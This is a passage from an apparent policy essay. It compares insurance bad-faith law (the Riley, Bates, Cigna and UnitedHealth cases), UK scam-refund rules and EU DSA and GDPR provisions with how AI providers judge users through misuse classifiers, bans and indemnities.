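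A similar exception would suit AI. A provider that monitors with reasonable care and misses a well-disguised attacker has a good claim to protection. That claim is much weaker if the provider had already identified the person as dangerous and made little effort to stop them from coming back. A court would then have to determine what the provider knew and when, and whether it could have linked the new account to the old one. The user's intent would still matter for dividing the damages, but the provider couldn't escape liability entirely by proving that the user meant harm.

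## Insurance cases: when the company that pays also judges the customer

Courts have dealt with a similar conflict of interest in insurance for decades. An insurer decides whether a customer's claim is honest, and keeps the money if it decides the claim isn't. Lawsuits against insurers have made internal targets and staff testimony public. The public has seen little evidence of this kind about misuse classifiers.

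### An accusation of arson

In February 2009 a fire damaged Andrew Riley's home in Pomfret, Connecticut. The town's fire marshal blamed an electrical fault inside a wall. Riley's insurer, Travelers, sent one of its own employees to investigate, and he concluded that someone had poured kerosene on the floor. Travelers denied Riley's claim and accused him of starting the fire on purpose.

In 2014 a jury rejected the accusation and awarded Riley about $504,000 for breach of contract and $1 million for emotional distress. The state's supreme court upheld the award five years later, according to Sistrunk's *Travelers Can't Escape $1.5M Policy Breach, Distress Award* (2019).

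Jurors had heard that the investigator pressed the fire marshal to change his finding. The trial judge thought they could also have concluded that the investigator fabricated evidence, or that he wanted to find arson to help his career, which he denied. But the jury didn't have to say which of these it believed, and the judge thought confirmation bias alone would have been enough. The verdict therefore shows that Travelers wrongly accused a customer, but not that it did so because of money.

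Some of the evidence that hurt Travelers came from its own employees. Travelers lost its argument that the courts should consider only what Riley had presented before the defence began, according to Carlton Fields' *The Insurer's Howler, or How Travelers Proved Its Insured's Case*. An outsider trying to prove that an AI provider misjudged a user would probably also depend on insiders.

Riley won the $1 million because of the accusation, which had left him lying awake expecting the police. The refusal to pay could not have supported that award by itself. An intent label could do the same kind of harm if the provider repeated it to the user's employer, but not if it stayed in the provider's database.

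### Why denying a valid claim can pay

If Riley had won only contract damages, Travelers would have paid roughly what it already owed him, plus interest and its own legal costs. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, calls this a one-sided gamble, because the insurer keeps the money if the customer gives up and generally pays only what it already owed if the customer sues and wins.

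Suppose a customer has a valid claim for $500,000 and a 40% chance of suing and winning. Paying the claim costs the insurer $500,000, while refusing it costs $200,000 on average, plus lawyers. To remove the advantage of refusing, a court would have to add $750,000 whenever such a customer wins. More generally, if the claim is C and the chance that the insurer eventually has to pay is q, the extra damages need to be:

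C × (1 − q) / q

If only 5% of customers with valid claims ever force the insurer to pay, the extra damages have to be 19 times the claim.

Customers can't do much about this by shopping around. Schwarcz points out that they have trouble judging in advance how reliably an insurer pays. They also often can't tell afterwards whether a refusal was justified.

US courts therefore allow customers to sue for bad faith, which means refusing or handling a claim unreasonably, and to recover more than the sum owed. Under a common test, an insurer is not liable for bad faith if its duty to pay was "fairly debatable", meaning it had a reasonable argument for refusing, even if that argument turns out to be wrong. Many states also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Travelers could have cited its investigator's report as a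 reasonable basis, but Riley had sued for breach of contract and for distress caused by the insurer's negligence, so he didn't have to meet the bad-faith test.

Courts in a growing number of states distinguish substantive bad faith, where the insurer's decision was itself unreasonable, from procedural bad faith, where the insurer handled the claim badly, for instance by barely investigating it or by accusing the customer of fraud without grounds. Even when the handling was bad, a customer in almost every state must at least show that the insurer was wrong to refuse the claim. An insurer that rejects a claim without reading it therefore usually owes nothing if the rejection was correct. Washington is one of the few states where the customer can sue over a bad investigation even if the insurer was right to refuse.

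The "fairly debatable" test would protect AI providers most of the time if it were applied to intent labels. Ferrao and colleagues found that people often disagree about whether a difficult prompt is harmful, so a provider could usually make a reasonable argument that the user was malicious. The test would not protect a provider whose own records showed that nobody had investigated, or that someone had and concluded that the user meant no harm.

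### Cancellation targets at Health Net

In January 2004 the California insurer Health Net cancelled Patsy Bates's policy while she was having chemotherapy for breast cancer. The company said she had left a heart problem off her application and understated her weight by about 35 pounds. Bates, a hairdresser, said a broker had filled in the form while she was styling a client's hair, and that she never meant to mislead anyone.

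Insurers in the state typically pulled a customer's records after a large claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health insurer tied bonuses to dropping sick policyholders*. Until then, a customer with a mistake on the form paid premiums like everyone else.

Bates took Health Net to arbitration, and the newspaper persuaded the arbitrator to open the hearing and release the documents. The documents showed that in 2002 the company's senior analyst for cancellations had a goal of 15 a month and averaged almost 23. In 2003 she cancelled 301 policies, one more than her goal. By 2005 her goal was to save the company at least $6.5 million. Between 2000 and 2006 Health Net cancelled about 1,600 policies and avoided $35.5 million in medical costs, or roughly $22,000 per policy.

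Health Net's lawyer replied that no more than $276 of the analyst's bonus in any year depended on cancellations. Her bonuses totalled just over $20,000 over the whole period, and she said they had never affected how she did her job. Even if both statements are true, they do little to help the company. The target was worse than the bonus, because it set how many misleading applications she should find before she had read any of them. The company's documents tied judgements about customers' honesty directly to its savings.

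The arbitrator had already ruled the cancellation invalid because of how Health Net sent Bates her policy. That ruling did not settle whether she had been honest. CBS News' *Canceled Cancer Patient Awarded $9 Million* reports that in 2008 he ordered the company to cover her unpaid bills of more than $129,000 and to pay $750,000 for distress and $8.4 million in punitive damages. He wrote that it was hard to imagine a policy "more reprehensible" than the bonuses.

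Under the formula above, an award that large would make it unprofitable to refuse a claim like hers even if only one such customer in 70 won. But most of the people Health Net dropped received far less. The company later agreed to pay up to $14 million to 800 former customers, with an expected average of $7,836, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net settles over rescissions*. That average is about a third of what the company had avoided paying per policy, though it also settled with hospitals.

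Health Net stopped cancelling policies until it could set up an outside panel to review cancellations. Even without paying bonuses, an AI provider that measured its safety staff by the number of accounts they banned would give them a similar reason to read ambiguous requests as malicious.

### Fraud flags at State Farm

Health Net relied on an analyst to find dishonest customers. Jacqueline Huskey filed *Huskey v. State Farm* in December 2022 over software that allegedly does similar work. She and a second plaintiff, Riian Wynn, are Black homeowners who say State Farm uses algorithms to predict fraud, and that these subject Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. After a storm tore the roof covering off Wynn's house and her neighbours' houses, her claim took about three months longer than that of a white neighbour with the same insurer.

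The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) describes their other main evidence, a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. State Farm asked 64% of Black customers for more paperwork, compared with 46% of white customers. It dealt with 30% of Black customers' claims within a month, compared with 39% of white customers'. These gaps deserve an explanation, but the survey can't show that an algorithm caused them. For example, the two groups may have had different kinds of damage.

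The plaintiffs also allege that such an algorithm can reinforce its own mistakes. If it sends more Black customers' claims to investigators, the investigators will find more fraud among Black customers, and the algorithm will learn from the result. A misuse classifier that uses account history could do the same, since an account that is watched more closely will collect more flags.

In September 2023 the judge let one claim under the federal Fair Housing Act go ahead, assuming, as judges do at that stage, that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Five months later another judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. After more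 than three years, the case has mainly shown how hard it is for customers to find out whether a classifier was used on them.

### Denials in bulk

More is known about the software that health insurers use to judge medical need. Its use shows what can happen to human review once a computer has produced an answer, though the software doesn't assess anyone's honesty.

Cigna's PxDx system checks each claim against a list of tests and the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts them. If a patient's diagnosis isn't on the list for that test, the system marks the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor signs off. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds.

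According to former executives, processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. PxDx made those claims cheap to refuse. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it predicted 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

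Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few who appealed. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, then rejected his first appeal because he had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overruled Cigna and the company paid, so refusing had cost it only the expense of the appeals.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was built to speed up payment, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2025) also denied in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna's financial stake varies by plan. It administers some plans for employers who pay the claims themselves, and the savings on those plans go first to the employer.

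When the parties filed their *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* in August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, but no court had ruled on how the doctors reviewed claims. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* describes an earlier ruling that dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits but let part of the case proceed.

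The second system, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility from facts such as age, diagnosis and living situation. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide many older Americans with their public health insurance. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the company stopped paying when the predicted days ran out, regardless of the patient's condition. They also allege that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the prediction, and that about 90% of the resulting denials were reversed on appeal.

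UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families proceed with two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations were true, but it may matter to other insurers. JD Supra's *AI Tools and Bad Faith Risk in Insurance Claim Handling* concludes that a bad-faith claim may survive an early challenge if the company promised professional review and automated outputs allegedly dominated the process.

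The closest parallel to moving a classifier's threshold for money comes from the 1990s, when the insurer Allstate used a program called Colossus to estimate what injury claims were worth. Gilinsky and Marlow (2024), in *Protecting Policyholders as AI Is Developed for Insurance Claims Handling*, write that Allstate adjusted the program to produce low estimates and encouraged staff to rely on them exclusively. Allstate had hired the consultants McKinsey to redesign its claims handling, and the public saw the more than 12,000 slides explaining the plan only after a judge held Allstate in contempt. Gilinsky and Marlow argue the policyholders' side, but if their account is right, Allstate changed its software's settings to save money, and customers could prove it only after a long fight over documents.

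### What appeals reveal about wrong denials

The 90% reversal rate in the nH Predict lawsuit is close to normal for Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2023, according to the health research group KFF, these insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

Insurers reversed about 9.6% of all the denials, but as with bans of AI users, the overturn rate isn't the error rate. A random sample gives a better estimate of how many denials were wrong. The US health department's inspector general examined 250 denials of advance approval that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

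People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some denials are reversed after new paperwork arrives. If the government had looked only at appeals, it could have overestimated the insurers' error rate sixfold. In the earlier example of the careless AI provider, the appeals made the error rate look far too low.

Appeal rates vary widely. According to federal data reported by PBS, health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Anthropic's rate of 3.5 appeals per 100 bans is between that figure and Medicare Advantage's. A patient often has a doctor who can send in more records, while a banned AI user may not know which request led to the ban.

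### How much weight a conflict deserves

Judges often have to assess a single refused claim without knowing how many other refusals were wrong. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered how much weight they should give the insurer's financial interest in such cases. Many employers' benefit plans give the insurer discretion to decide who qualifies, and courts overturn its decision only if it abused that discretion. AI providers seek similar discretion when their terms let them act on what they have "determined" about a user.

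Wanda Glenn had a heart condition and stopped working at the retailer Sears. MetLife ran Sears's disability plan and also paid the benefits. It paid her for two years and steered her towards applying for federal disability benefits, which required her to show that she couldn't work. She succeeded, and most of her federal back payment went to MetLife. MetLife then decided that she could do a desk job and stopped paying.

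The Supreme Court held that MetLife's double role was a conflict of interest and that judges should weigh it along with other factors. It upheld a ruling in Glenn's favour, in part because MetLife had relied on one medical report while giving less attention to others that contradicted it. The court said the conflict should count for more if an insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the insurer has taken steps against bias. Such steps include separating the staff who decide claims from those with an interest in the company's finances, and penalising inaccurate decisions whichever side they benefit.

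Health Net fails the second test badly because it gave its analyst a target for cancellations and apparently no matching penalty for wrong ones. A provider could pass by holding its staff responsible for banning harmless users as well as for missing attackers. The penalties could differ, since a missed attack may do much more damage than a mistaken ban, but they would have to be based on the harm to people outside the company rather than the effect on its revenue.

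Separating claims reviewers from the company's finances protects customers less when software makes most of the decision. Cigna's PxDx list would have produced the same denials even if its doctors had known nothing about the company's finances. For a misuse classifier, the provider would have to separate the people who set the threshold, choose which errors to fix and decide how much to spend on appeals. That separation can never be complete, because someone has to approve the appeals budget.

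Unlike the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts would have considered the conflict only if there was evidence that it had affected the decision. Justice Antonin Scalia took a similar view in dissent. Their approach avoids condemning an honest insurer for its position alone, but it requires the customer to prove what happened inside the company, which took a contempt order in the Allstate case. The majority's rule gives the company, which has the records, a reason to show that it has protected its decisions from the conflict.

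### Whether to punish a bad process

Schwarcz thinks courts should give more weight to how an insurer reached its decision. If a machine refuses a claim without meaningful human review, courts should treat that as strong evidence of procedural bad faith. Some states might allow damages even when the refusal was correct.

He argues that people value a fair hearing apart from the result, and that a customer nobody has listened to is harmed even if the decision is correct. He also doubts that adding a human reviewer at the end is enough. Reviewers tend to anchor on the computer's answer, and disagreeing with it takes more work than approving it. An insurer could avoid much of the problem by using AI to approve claims quickly and leaving refusals to people. The insurer Lemonade reported that about 55% of its claim approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025.

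The legal scholar Alan Sykes made the best-known economic case against generous bad-faith damages in 1996. He accepted that extra damages could in principle stop insurers from refusing claims they know are valid. But a court sees only that a refusal turned out to be wrong, and it can easily mistake an honest dispute for a dishonest one. Insurers then pay doubtful or fraudulent claims to stay out of court, and other customers cover the cost through their premiums. Competition and reputation may also restrain insurers without help from the courts.

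Schwarcz replies that customers know too little about how insurers handle claims for competition to work well. He concedes that bad-faith law appears to raise the cost of insurance. That evidence doesn't settle the argument, because payouts would rise whether insurers stopped cheating people with valid claims or gave in to people with invalid ones.

Sykes's worry applies with more force to AI misuse, because a stranger may get hurt when an AI provider is too lenient, whereas an insurer's leniency makes its customers pay slightly more. The threshold formula shows how damages could make a provider too lenient. In the earlier example, where the provider earned 10 from every flag and the right threshold was 0.10, damages averaging 60 for each harmless user it flagged would raise its threshold to about 0.27. The provider would then ignore users with a one in four chance of being malicious.

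Schwarcz acknowledges that his proposal also has practical problems. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone because they overrule it when it is right, so compulsory review could make decisions less accurate. Nobody has found a good way to define meaningful review. A minimum time encourages reviewers to focus on how long they spend, and a low rate of disagreement could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are afraid to object. Several states now require a health professional to review certain denials, but Schwarcz notes that none of their laws sets a required review time.

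Schwarcz's reform would also not help many of the people it seems designed for. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, blocks state bad-faith claims over employers' plans, which provide health coverage to more than 150 million people. Members of these plans, including the patients in the Cigna lawsuit, can recover the benefits they are owed but not damages for how the insurer handled their claim.

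### How far the comparison with AI providers goes

Insurance customers buy a promise of later payment, while most AI users buy immediate access to a service. The insurance comparison therefore fits a few of an AI provider's decisions fairly well and the rest poorly.

The comparison with insurance works best for copyright indemnities, which are also promises to pay later. Like an insurer that wrongly denies a claim, a provider that wrongly refuses to honour an indemnity may keep the money, and the worst likely result is having to pay what it already owed. Prepaid credit is similar on a smaller scale, since a provider that wrongly keeps it is likely, at worst, to have to give it back.

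But AI customers mostly lack the legal protection that policyholders have. In *Freeman & Mills v. Belcher Oil* (1995), California's supreme court declined to extend bad-faith damages to ordinary commercial contracts. A customer whose provider wrongly refuses an indemnity could generally recover only contract damages, and a liability cap might reduce those. In that respect, the provider has more reason to refuse than an insurer does.

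The comparison is much weaker for refused requests and ordinary bans. A user whose request is blocked can often try another model the same day, whereas Riley couldn't buy fire insurance for a house that had already burned. The financial incentives also tend to be opposite, because an insurer saves the whole claim by refusing it, while a provider that bans a subscriber usually loses future income.

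Travelers had three months to examine a fire that had already happened, while an AI provider's classifier has seconds to judge an attack that may never take place. If the provider waited for a full investigation before blocking a request, it could help with the attack, so it can't give every blocked request the hearing that Schwarcz wants for insurance customers. But it could give users a hearing before it keeps their credit or refuses an indemnity, because delaying those decisions by a few weeks endangers nobody.

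Injury lawsuits fit the insurance model least. OpenAI never promised to compensate Adam Raine's family, and a jury, not the company, would decide whether he misused ChatGPT. The nearest insurance parallel is Health Net's search through Patsy Bates's application after she became ill. The application had not changed since Health Net accepted it, and the company kept collecting her premiums until her treatment became expensive.

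## Rules that regulators have written for companies judging their own customers

Health Net would need much stronger grounds to cancel Patsy Bates's policy today. Since 2010 the Affordable Care Act has let US health insurers cancel cover retroactively only if the customer committed fraud or intentionally misrepresented an important fact. Legislators and regulators have written several other rules for insurers, banks and online platforms that gain or lose depending on what they conclude about their customers. There is little evidence about the effects of most of these rules. The main exception is a UK scheme for refunding victims of payment scams, which an outside evaluator has studied in detail.

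### Narrower grounds for cancelling

The federal regulations under the Act include an example that closely resembles Bates's case. An application form asks whether anything else is relevant to the applicant's health, and the applicant forgets to mention two visits to a psychologist six years earlier. The applicant later gets breast cancer, and the insurer finds out about the visits. The insurer can't cancel the cover, because the omission was an accident. An insurer with grounds to cancel must give 30 days' notice, and the customer can appeal to an outside reviewer.

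Before the Act, many states let an insurer cancel a policy over an innocent mistake if it was important enough. Requiring intent protects people who fill in forms carelessly, but it also gives insurers more reason to find intent, because they cannot cancel retroactively without it. An analyst with a target of 15 cancellations a month could still meet it by calling more mistakes deliberate.

The effect of the narrower ground by itself is hard to judge, because the Act also removed most of insurers' motive to cancel policies. Since 2014 insurers have had to accept individual customers whatever their health and can't charge sick people more, so they have little reason to ask about old heart problems. The copyright indemnities that AI providers offered in 2025 were closer to the older insurance rule, because their "should have known" exclusions could apply to careless customers as well as dishonest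 ones.

### Requiring a person to decide

Several states now restrict how health insurers use software to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), enacted in September, allows only a licensed clinician competent to judge the specific medical question to deny or change a request on that ground. The law also requires any software to consider the patient's own history, so an insurer can't rely only on data about similar patients.

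The Texas Legislature followed in 2025 with a law that forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly" and lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect such systems at any time. An earlier draft, *S.B. No. 815*, would also have stopped software from suggesting or recommending a denial. The final law dropped those words, so a system can probably still recommend a denial that a doctor then approves, although "partly" could be read to forbid this too.

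Under Washington's law, in force since June 2026, insurers may use AI to approve a request, but a licensed provider must review it before an insurer can deny it as medically unnecessary, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). Schwarcz recommends a similar division of labour.

The reviewer may simply approve what the computer has decided. California required a licensed clinician to make these denials long before SB 1120, and Cigna's doctors did sign theirs, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. A law that requires a signature doesn't stop a doctor from signing without reading, and it may even help the insurer, which can tell a court that a qualified person made the decision.

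Some states therefore also collect figures on the results. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their denials that AI aided, according to the National Law Review. Maryland requires quarterly reports on the number of denials, the type of service and whether the insurer used AI or other software. Its commissioner may investigate a significant rise, according to Holland & Knight (2026). These figures can't show whether the extra denials were wrong, but they give a regulator a reason to investigate. Nobody outside Anthropic had the power to do so when the company's bans rose almost eightfold without explanation.

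The Texas law limits the use of software to decide whether a patient needs an operation, but it doesn't prohibit automated systems for fraud detection, which is closer to what a misuse classifier does. This exception is defensible if a fraud flag only starts an investigation. However, an investigation can itself do harm if an honest customer with a hole in the roof has to wait three months for it to end.

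All these laws are too recent to show whether they have reduced wrongful denials.

### Making the company prove its case

When a customer tells a bank that she never made a transfer, the bank may save money by disbelieving her. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 therefore requires the bank to prove that she authorised the transfer if the dispute reaches court. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing the theft loses at most $50, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

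The Act also lets a customer collect triple damages if the bank knowingly and wilfully rejected her claim when the evidence couldn't reasonably support that conclusion, or if it kept her money during the dispute and didn't investigate in good faith. It gives no comparable remedy to a user whose AI provider wrongly keeps prepaid credit.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a bank receives 100 disputes over $500 transfers. The bank can prove 10 claims false, customers can prove 70 true, and neither side can prove anything about the other 20, of which 15 are honest. If customers carry the burden, 15 honest people lose a total of $7,500. If the bank carries it, five dishonest people gain a total of $2,500. Putting the burden on the bank does less damage here, but it would do more damage than putting it on customers if it attracted many more liars. In a survey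 by PYMNTS, a US trade publication, false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, about double their share a year earlier (*False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars*, 2026).

This US rule generally doesn't help people whom a scammer tricks into making a transfer, because the law counts that transfer as authorised. In the UK, payment firms have had to refund most such victims since 7 October 2024. The scheme covers domestic transfers by consumers, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. A firm can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or lied about it, or if the firm proves that the customer was grossly negligent, meaning much worse than careless. The negligence exception doesn't apply to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

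The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half of the refund. Before the scheme, receiving firms generally refunded nothing. The receiving firm is in much the same position as the platform in Hua and Spier's model, because the person doing the harm is its customer.

### UK refunds before and after October 2024

Refunds used to depend heavily on the victim's bank. The table gives the share of scam losses that the 14 largest banking groups refunded for transfers made before 7 October 2024, in cases they closed that year. The figures come from the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the industry's term for a transfer that the victim makes.)

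| Banking group | Losses refunded | Banking group | Losses refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | 85% | Clydesdale, Virgin Money | 67% |
| TSB | 80% | Co-operative Bank | 62% |
| Barclays | 77% | Starling | 55% |
| NatWest, RBS, Ulster Bank | 75% | Lloyds, Bank of Scotland, Halifax | 49% |
| Santander | 73% | AIB | 31% |
| Metro Bank | 70% | Monzo | 25% |
| HSBC, First Direct | 68% | Danske Bank | 24% |

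Together these banks refunded 60% of the money. Their customers didn't all face the same scams, which may explain some of the gap between Nationwide and Danske. In 2023, members of a voluntary code refunded 68% of losses, while most other firms refunded only 17%. The code either led its members to refund more or at least attracted the more generous firms.

Since October 2024 the regulator has published totals instead of figures for named banks. It hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the scheme. Frontier's *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared firms without naming them and found that they refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, partly because they recorded scams differently. Across the market, the refund rate rose from 54% before the scheme to 65% after it began.

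The Payment Systems Regulator says that in the scheme's first year, victims got back 88% of the money they lost, compared with Frontier's 65%. The regulator's figure counts only claims that firms accepted as reimbursable, while Frontier's includes scams that the scheme doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

That makes the 88% a poor measure of how fairly firms judge claims. Customers made about 269,000 claims, and the firms decided that 188,000 were reimbursable. If a firm received 100 equal claims, refunded 60 in full and wrongly ruled the other 40 outside the scheme, it would report a refund rate of 100%. The regulator has no data from the receiving firms to check these decisions against. Many of the rejections are probably correct, since a quarrel with a builder over bad work isn't a scam. But the scheme made it harder to refuse a claim by blaming the customer, so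 a firm that wanted to avoid paying would now do better to dispute what kind of claim it was.

Firms seldom blame the customer. They rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution and 0.2% because the customer had invented the scam, although some told Frontier that they suspected more false claims than they could prove. Frontier found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the scheme existed, which would limit any effect it had on how careful they were.

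### How firms responded to paying for scams

Having to pay seems to have made firms try harder to prevent scams. Frontier estimates that monthly losses in the scheme's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, after adjusting for seasonal variation, a fall of £73 million a year. The firms that had been receiving the most stolen money, relative to their size, improved the most. The worst five cut their rate by 52% to 94%, while none of the best five cut theirs by more than 23%. Hua and Spier's model predicts roughly this pattern, because the firms with the most harmful customers had the most to lose from the new liability.

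There are other possible explanations for the improvement. The scheme applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected firms for comparison. Firms with unusually bad figures one year also tend to improve the next, whatever the law. In interviews, however, firms said the scheme had prompted or sped up many of their new controls, including closer monitoring of incoming payments.

The banks' trade body, UK Finance, disputes that refunds are stopping fraud and points out that, by its own count, these scams rose 19% in 2025. Losses rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. Frontier's method is better suited to a policy with a definite start date. But victims of investment scams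 can take a year and a half to come forward, and Frontier couldn't yet say whether those scams had fallen too.

Some scammers may also have moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier puts the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year before allowing for this shift. If the scheme caused the whole increase, and if scams that victims haven't yet reported fell at the same rate as reported ones, the range becomes a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The evidence that firms respond to liability is therefore stronger than the evidence that the scheme has a large net benefit for society.

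Publishing each bank's refund rate, which the regulator began doing in October 2023, had much less effect. Frontier found that firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with rivals, and not as a main reason to spend more on prevention. There was also no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. AI providers that published their error rates might face equally little pressure from customers, although auditors and courts could still use the rates.

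### Reasons and outside appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a way to challenge a company's judgement without going to court. Under Article 17, a company that stores users' content must explain why it removed something or suspended an account, including the facts it relied on, the rule it thinks the user broke and whether it used automated tools. In its general policy, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users of the details and reasons.

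Online platforms, the services that spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small. They must let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision, and they can't leave complaints entirely to software. A user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, though the body's decision isn't binding. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. If it wins, the user normally doesn't have to cover the platform's costs.

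These bodies often overturn platforms' decisions, and their own incentives may contribute to that. The user chooses which body to approach, so a body with a reputation for favouring users should attract more cases and more fees. The law forbids paying a body according to who wins, but that doesn't remove this incentive.

The bodies also depend on the platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, found that about 3,300 were within its remit and decided about 1,500. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were often slow to cooperate, according to Dawn. *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, in The Sun (Malaysia), reports YouTube's objection that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards to receive users' data. An AI provider could make that objection more forcefully, because a dispute over a ban may depend on months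 of private conversations, but the user could answer it by consenting to the disclosure.

Very large services must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have done certain other work for the company in the previous year, can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row and can't take a fee that depends on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, who may want to be rehired for up to nine more years.

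### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. It must then let the person ask for human review, give their side and contest the result.

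European courts have looked closely at whether human reviewers contribute anything to a decision. In 2023 Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had made the decisions to close several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. In December of that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. An AI provider that bans people based on a classifier's score therefore can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm".

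These rulings address the problem of reviewers who simply approve automated decisions better than a minimum review time would, because they depend on what the reviewer actually did. But somebody has to sue first. Article 22 also protects only people whom the decision significantly affects. That could include a freelance programmer who loses the account they use for work, but probably not someone who has to wait a minute longer for an answer.

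### Governance and testing

US insurance regulators have also written rules for how insurers manage their algorithms. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and roughly half the states had issued a version by 2025. It tells insurers to keep a written programme for controlling their AI systems, including those they buy from other companies, and warns that regulators may ask to see the records. Unlike the Texas law, the bulletin expressly covers fraud detection.

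The bulletin sets no maximum error rate and requires no particular test. An insurer could thoroughly document a system that is still biased, but a regulator would at least know which documents to ask for.

Colorado goes further with a 2021 law that forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. The law covers how insurers handle claims as well as whom they insure. The state began with governance rules for life insurers and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. A draft testing rule from 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. If approval rates differed by at least five percentage points between groups, the insurer would have had to look for the cause.

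An auditor could use the same method to test a misuse classifier for financial bias, comparing high-spending customers with low-spending ones, or customers who have prepaid credit to lose with those who don't. This test would be easier to run than Colorado's because a provider already knows what each customer spends and wouldn't have to estimate it.

### Which of these rules bind AI providers

The insurance and payment rules don't apply to an AI provider's decisions about its own users. An insurer that buys an AI system may contractually require the provider to keep records or allow inspections, but those terms protect the insurer's customers, not the provider's.

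European law applies to chatbots, though it's unclear how far. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. That is more than four times the 45 million threshold at which the strictest duties can apply. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which makes audits and risk assessments compulsory from January 2027. Anthropic said its services were well below the 45 million threshold in the six months to October 2025.

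Banned users have the right to complain and to use an outside dispute body only if the service is an online platform, and a search engine isn't automatically one. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform. It stores what users type, which would make it a hosting service that has to give them reasons for a ban, and it lets people share customised versions called GPTs, as a platform would. A private chat doesn't fit the definition of a platform well, because nothing in it is shared with the public. The Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the status of the chat function unsettled.

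The companies' reports also leave the question open. OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the complaints rule, and Anthropic says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

| Rule | Does it bind AI providers? |
|---|---|
| US limits on cancelling health cover and on automated denials | No |
| US burden of proof for disputed transfers, and UK scam refunds | No |
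| US insurance commissioners' bulletin and Colorado's rules | No, except through contracts with insurers |
| EU duty to enforce terms objectively | Yes, for services under the Digital Services Act |
| EU duty to give reasons | Yes for stored content, but disputed for ordinary chats |
| EU complaints process and outside dispute bodies | Probably for features that share content publicly, doubtful for private chats |
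| EU yearly audits | ChatGPT, from January 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions about individuals without meaningful human involvement |

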